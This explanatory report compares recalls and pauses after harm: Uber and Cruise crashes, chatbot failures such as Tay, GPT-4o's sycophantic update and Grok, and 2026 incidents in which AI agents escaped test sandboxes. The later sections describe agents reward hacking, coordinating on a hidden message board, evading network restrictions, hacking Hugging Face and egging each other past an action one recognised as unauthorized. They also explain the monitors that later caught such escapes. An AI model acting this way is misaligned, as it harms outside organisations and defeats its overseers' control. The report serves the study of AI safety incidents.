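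The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and people watch a machine less closely when they seldom have to intervene, which is known as automation complacency. Adding a second person and constant monitoring addressed this tendency, while punishing her did not.

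Uber suspended its road tests everywhere the next day, a week before Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test. It restarted in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. To turn Volvo's automatic braking back on, Uber's engineers moved their own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should control the brakes. These problems could therefore be solved in about nine months, but Uber had not solved them while it was expanding the tests.

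In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The safeguards had been back in place for two years, and the pandemic had cut Uber's income from rides, so cost explains the sale better than the crash does. Uber now offers its customers rides in driverless cars run by other companies, including Waymo, which has the same owner as Google. Aurora began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025.

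### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials. When Cruise published a law firm's findings, it acknowledged that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff did not mention it in the meetings because they planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself". InsideEVs reported that in all but one of the meetings, poor internet connections prevented or may have prevented officials from seeing the whole accident clearly. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video because it was intent on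 shifting blame to the other driver.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The suspension had no end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. The DMV objected to both the danger and the misrepresentation, so it is impossible to say whether it would have suspended Cruise if the company had described the dragging openly on 3 October. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the United States, which California could not have required.

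The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. That conclusion deserves caution because, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

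Cruise fixed the software quickly, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. It resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024, starting in Phoenix. That December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. GM moved the technical work into driver assistance for private cars, and in 2025 it announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

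### Suspension, repair and commercial exit

Regulators suspended all three activities, but none of them banned one for good.

| | Regulator's order | Technical repair | Owner's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Grounded in the US from March 2019 to November 2020 | New MCAS software, wiring and pilot training | None |
| Uber's test cars | Arizona suspension in March 2018, after Uber had stopped | Second operator, Volvo's braking, new software | Sale agreed in December 2020 |
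| Cruise's taxis | California suspension in October 2023 | Software recall in November 2023 | GM ended funding in December 2024 |

Boeing had far more reason than Uber or GM to pay for a long repair. The MAX was its best-selling aircraft, and few other manufacturers could supply airlines with thousands of similar jets. Uber and GM were spending heavily on self-driving services that earned little, so a delay gave them a reason to reconsider the whole investment.

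Ford and Volkswagen made the same kind of exit without a comparable accident when they closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022. Cruise's exit is more closely linked to its crash, because Waymo kept carrying paying passengers in San Francisco during the 14 months between the crash and GM's decision. The suspension therefore helped to create the competition that GM cited, even though California had left Cruise free to reapply for its permits.

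## Chatbots withdrawn, restricted or kept after public harm, 2016 to 2026

The developer of a chatbot can change it for every user within a day, because the model usually runs on the developer's own computers, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to get a redesigned 737 MAX back into service. Companies have acted within a day when the harm was public and few people depended on the product. They took much longer when the harm happened in private conversations. OpenAI brought back one model because paying customers wanted it.

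### How a developer can correct a released model

A developer that controls access to its model has several ways to deal with a problem:

- Roll back: return users to an earlier version of the model.
- Change the instructions: edit the system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This needs no new training, but the model may not always follow it.
- Limit: cap the number of requests, or block particular users or uses.
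- Filter: have a second program check requests or answers and stop some of them.
- Restrict by age: keep children out of some features, which requires working out who is a child.
- Remove: take the model out of service, for a time or for good.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend in *Deployment corrections* that developers prepare in advance to restrict their models. In one hypothetical case, a company discovers that people are using its model for political sabotage and cuts the number of requests each customer can make per hour, except for emergency services and other critical customers it had approved beforehand. Without such preparation, a company may hesitate to restrict a model that its customers' products depend on. It may also fear lawsuits, lost income and competitors that keep selling similar models.

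A developer cannot effectively withdraw or restrict a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without any connection to the developer, even if the developer deletes the original. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer will not see most breaches, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Developers therefore have to decide whether an open model is too dangerous before they release it.

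### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users found that they could make it repeat whatever they typed. Within about 16 hours it was posting racist messages and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, the company apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness that its testing had missed. That December it released Zo, a more cautious chatbot that avoided politics.

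Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, on 15 November 2022, and promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Scientists soon showed that it wrote convincing text that contained false claims and invented references. Meta closed the public demonstration on 17 November but left the model's weights available to researchers.

Neither company had much to lose by withdrawing its system, since Tay was an experiment, Galactica was a research demonstration, and neither had paying customers. Two weeks after Galactica's demonstration closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references. It attracted a million users within days, and OpenAI kept it online while working on the errors. Demand was probably not the only reason ChatGPT stayed online, since OpenAI had warned users about mistakes and had not presented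 it as a scientific authority.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

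In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

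A simplified example with invented figures shows how a new signal can have this effect. The reward is a weighted average of a quality score and a user approval score. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the reward, the honest answer earns 0.76 and the flattering one 0.54. If approval counts for half, the honest answer earns 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery. The flattering answer earns more whenever approval counts for more than 37.5%.

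Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it because of that reaction. Users' approval had also helped to cause the fault, so a trial that relied on it was unlikely to catch a model that was too eager to please.

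By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It edited the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began replacing the update with the previous version for all users, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and to announce even small updates. It kept training on users' ratings and did not promise to stop, as it still described them as often useful.

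### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and it was back within a week.

Other people would sue over the same warmth that these users missed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group representing several plaintiffs, argues that ChatGPT exploited vulnerable users and made them dependent on it. Its claims focus on the design of GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI began passing sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a different model, a restriction that some of GPT-4o's admirers resented.

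OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Thousands of people signed petitions, but this time the company did not change its mind. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let people select a warmer style. The 0.1% figure may understate demand if OpenAI counted free users, who had been unable to select GPT-4o since August 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people.

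OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits as a reason. They may have influenced the decision, but the company had tried to replace the model before the first prominent death case reached court.

### Companion chatbots and the deaths of young users

Companion chatbots simulate a friend, partner or fictional character. On Character.AI, one of the best-known services, users talk to characters that other users have created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had ties to Character.AI.

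Character.AI first added safeguards. It directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, introduced a more restricted model for teenagers and offered parents weekly reports on their children's use. More families sued. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. On 29 October, a day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The company's ban took effect on 25 November, 21 months after Setzer's death. Under-18s could still make videos and interactive stories.

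The company withdrew the practice for minors, the group most at risk, and kept it for everyone else. It said that fewer than one in ten of its users were minors, which limited the business it stood to lose.

OpenAI faced a similar case in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company. Raine had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents alleged that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard and had not applied it. On the day of the lawsuit, the company published a list of improvements it hoped to make.

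OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed other mental health restrictions a month later, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

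Children can lie about their age, so in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how old an account is and when it is used. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter settings, and adults flagged by mistake can prove their age. Errors are unavoidable. In an invented example where 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, a system that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 10 minors and restrict 45 adults, a third of everyone flagged. A company can catch more minors by flagging more adults, but this makes the safeguard less popular with paying customers.

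Cases continued after the new measures. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says that ChatGPT had information indicating his age and that its conversations with him moved over three months from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism. They also say that he asked it directly about suicide 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. It is unclear whether they had linked their accounts to his. If they had not, the case shows a limit of parental controls, which only help families who know about them and set them up.

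In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls. OpenAI has thus modified its service for minors, while Character.AI stopped offering them open-ended conversation, the central part of its service. A plausible reason is that teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and general questions as well as for company, so a ban on open-ended conversation would remove far more than the dangerous use.

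### The court cases

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the Garcia family and others. A settlement compensates a family without establishing legal fault, so it gives other developers little guidance.

In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve of the cases against OpenAI to proceed together, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By June there were at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Some of the complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so a verdict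 is probably a long way off.

OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that the death resulted from "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of service prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide. Industrial companies similarly blamed operators for accidents. Whatever its legal merits, the argument is particularly weak on safety, because a person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to follow the terms of service.

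In separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). American law often holds a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. If courts accept OpenAI's argument, plaintiffs will have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

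Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, British Columbia in September, and eight more US states on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states want civil penalties and orders to stop OpenAI misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and some want the company to delete data collected from minors, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported. These remedies would not require OpenAI to withdraw anything. The Habib family wants more, including restrictions on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe.

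The lawsuits can show what a chatbot wrote to one person, but they are poor evidence of how often chatbots contribute to suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whether or not they had used ChatGPT, and it may have helped others. Families still have good reason to object if a company could see that a child was in danger and did nothing.

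### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, a few days after xAI had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. xAI later blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and led Grok to imitate extremist posts by X users.

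Tay was online for about as long as the Grok incident lasted and posted similar things. Microsoft took Tay down permanently, whereas xAI launched a new version of Grok, Grok 4, the day after the offensive posts. Within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Much of the difference is probably because Grok was xAI's main product, while Tay was a side project for Microsoft. The public may also have become more used to chatbot failures.

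### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million images of women and children. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that at least 23,000 showed children.

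X first warned that it would punish users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It then limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, who could still make such content. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 14 January xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, Muvija M reported for Reuters in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

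Those restrictions were incomplete. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports, which EU law requires, and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. These failures were more basic than OpenAI's with GPT-4o, because a company can predict without subtle tests that people will ask an image editor to remove clothes.

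The regulators' formal cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October 2026, and Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts of unverified age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December.

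Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of a gap in British law, but the company, now called SpaceXAI, accepted limits on the app after Ofcom approached it. Ofcom reported that SpaceXAI had blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped users in Britain from making pornography with Grok or having sexually explicit conversations with its companion characters. The pornography block applies to British internet addresses, so SpaceXAI can keep the feature elsewhere.

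The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if the EU does not enforce its existing ones. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that, a week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

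### What moved each company

| Case | Company's response | Time taken | Most likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Withdrawn | Under a day | Embarrassment |
| Galactica, 2022 | Demonstration withdrawn, weights kept | Two days | Criticism from scientists |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Rolled back | Three days | Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring |
| GPT-4o's removal, 2025 | Reinstated for subscribers | Under a week | Users who wanted it kept |
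| Character.AI for under-18s, 2025 | Open-ended chat withdrawn | 13 months after the first lawsuit | Lawsuits, regulators and legislators |
| ChatGPT for under-18s, 2025 | Modified | One month after the Raine lawsuit | Lawsuits |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Modified | About a day | Public outrage |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Modified | About two weeks | Regulators |

Deaths alone did not bring quick changes. Character.AI announced new safeguards when Garcia sued, eight months after Setzer's death, and OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued. The families first had to make private conversations public. The other harms in the table were visible almost at once, because the chatbots posted on social networks or users shared examples there. The pattern was similar at the US Marine Corps' depots, where abuse that outsiders could not see lasted longest.

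Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate bill. Each could have contributed to the decision, and it is hard to say which was decisive. The small share of users affected must have made it easier. Withdrawing a chatbot from paying adults can be harder, as OpenAI found when their protest led it to restore GPT-4o within days.

Advertisers seem to have played little part. OpenAI and Character.AI depended mainly on subscriptions and investors at the time. IBM, Disney and other large companies stopped advertising on X in late 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, so X had already lost some of the advertisers most likely to object to Grok. In the most serious cases, however, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with a platform.

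## Training and testing at OpenAI and Anthropic after the failures of 2026

Tay, GPT-4o and Grok failed after public release, but in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Both companies stopped some of their training and testing for days or weeks, and in September OpenAI stopped much more of it after another breach. By the end of November they had restarted most of this work under tighter controls. OpenAI now trains its most capable models, known as frontier models, without live internet access, and Anthropic runs its hacking tests without it by default. Both still turn off some safeguards when they test how well their models can hack.

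### Why developers reduce safeguards to test hacking

In a hacking test, or cyber evaluation, developers give a model a target with a security flaw and score it on whether it can break in. The model works as an agent, running commands on a computer, reading the results and choosing its next step, often for hours without a person involved. Developers put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach.

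The safeguards on released models would distort tests of what the models can do. Anthropic uses separate programs to read the requests to its released models and their answers, and to block work such as writing malware (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If a model can solve half the tasks in a test but its safeguards block it on four-fifths of them, it will score 10%, and the developer will underestimate what it could do for a thief who stole its weights or a user who got round the safeguards. Testing that does not underestimate a model's abilities is a common element of developers' safety policies, according to METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models.

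The result also determines how carefully the developer must handle the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" ability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If a test underestimated a model's ability, OpenAI might keep training a dangerous model without the safeguards its own rules require.

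Anthropic says hacking tests are unusually likely to go wrong because they favour models that persist and find ways round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs would be 63%.

A developer testing whether a model can carry out attacks has reason to turn off filters that refuse to write them, because the filters hide the ability being measured. It has no such reason to turn off a monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the sandbox, because the monitor does not lower any score the agent could earn legitimately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had built monitors for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on the tests that went wrong in July.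 It had therefore removed more protection than the measurement required. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during such a test more than 100-fold.

### Warning signs from May and the July intrusion

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. For many of the training tasks it had given the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. On 12 May one agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May another had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May.

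On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the service as an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages. The hacking tests then restarted. The people leading that response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May and June.

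This fits Turner's account of an incubation period. In Dahlin and colleagues' terms, the security team had the motivation to learn but not the opportunity, so it fixed only what it knew about. By 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, agents had set up the message board again and regained internet access.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Some of them looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's monitoring tools.

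Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July after another alert. It linked the intrusion to its agents the next day and made its role public on 21 July. One internal research model had caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents would probably discuss hard tasks more than easy ones anyway, but such a large difference suggests that tasks with no apparent solution drove the search for outside help.

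Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They had read that the public version of ExploitGym checks how a model found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI was using its own version, which had no such check, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and took no part. One stopped because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A developer that watched a few dozen runs could easily have seen only the cautious behaviour.

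### Reward hacking as a cause

OpenAI traced the intrusion partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced the habit of probing the surrounding systems, and the model may have carried this into the hacking tests.

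Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose that cheating works one time in 20 and an honest attempt never does. With a reward of 1 for each apparent success, cheating earns 0.05 on average and honesty earns nothing, so training favours cheating however rarely it works. OpenAI's remedy is to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Let c be the average reward for cheating, h the average reward for honest effort and r the reward for stopping. Training favours stopping on impossible tasks and honest effort on difficult ones if

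c < r < h.

If the reward for stopping, r, is 0.1, the model earns more by stopping than by cheating. But it will also learn to give up on a hard task that honest effort solves 8% of the time. As models become better at cheating, the expected reward from cheating, c, rises and narrows the range of suitable values for r, unless the developer also catches and penalises the cheating.

Anthropic tested the link between reward hacking and dangerous behaviour. An RL environment is a training task together with the computer system it runs in and the rule that scores it. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the year's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to other companies. It was also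 willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, did not behave as badly.

The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce this behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused the incidents, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the flaws and used another AI model to simulate the computers under attack. Anthropic considers cheating in training one cause among several. It also benefits from the comparison with its released models, which supports its claim that its clean-up prevented worse problems.

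That clean-up began in February, when Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also piling caveats onto its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour, changed the environments and continued the run. Catching the problem early made it easy to correct. Anthropic had detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in that earlier model's training.

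By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Training on this text could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the system. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or set-up errors. A flagged environment could return only after it had been fixed and reviewers had recertified it.

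The freeze stopped changes to the environments, a narrower step than stopping training. Its main weakness was human review. Reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake in June, when they received a real alert and let the test continue.

### The August pause and its two triggers

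Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research computing clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also quarantined the research model's weights.

Concern about Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, also prompted the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that the company announced on 18 August. On 7 August it had disclosed that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI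 paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the Preparedness Framework would have required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards for it even if no agent had ever escaped. The paused training also involved models intended for release, whereas the research model behind the intrusion was not. The accident alone therefore does not explain the pause, but it made it much clearer which controls were missing by exposing particular faults in the sandboxes and gaps in the monitoring.

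OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated reviewers. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A better sandbox is mostly a one-off expense, but OpenAI must keep paying for monitoring as long as it trains models, which exposes monitoring to the kind of budget pressure that delayed the flare at Texas City.

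The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported two outside opinions on the pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, regardless of schedule. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but expected how long it lasts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

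OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through the new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because during its investigation OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A harder test came in September, with a breach that the developers had not anticipated.

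### The breach of 20 September

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues about a blog post, using only a stored, offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other routes and found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. After a successful trial, it sent 18 questions to a third-party public chatbot.

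This near miss was far less serious than the July intrusion, yet OpenAI responded with a wider pause. It stopped the run, then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI could not easily treat the incident as proof that its safeguards worked, because it had written down its assumptions in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had failed. The previous breach, only two months earlier, probably also influenced the response.

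The second assumption held, as monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run should have stopped automatically and did not, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August covered this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

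OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on attacking its own system further to look for others. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the breach. It did not resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model has to try something before training can discourage it. Better rewards can make dangerous attempts rarer, but the sandbox and the monitoring still have to deal with the first attempts.

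During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI behaviour at each new level of ability is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Its guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend checking training data both by hand and with AI agents, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and using a high-priority alert that automatically pauses a run, the step that had failed eight days earlier.

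In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the rules that had emerged. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central control can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the slower pace.

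Offline copies of the web, roughly like simulators for airline pilots, let these models practise most of a task without endangering outsiders. The copies are imperfect, as early simulators were. The September agent began testing its network access after its offline search failed, so a poor copy may encourage escape attempts. The restriction applies to training. Models get wider access once OpenAI's employees use them for practical work, and the company then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on other controls.

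The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The eleven-day pause was much shorter than the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX. But OpenAI stopped nearly all work on its most capable models within days of a breach that caused no known damage, while the FAA let the MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people.

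### Anthropic's tests after 30 July

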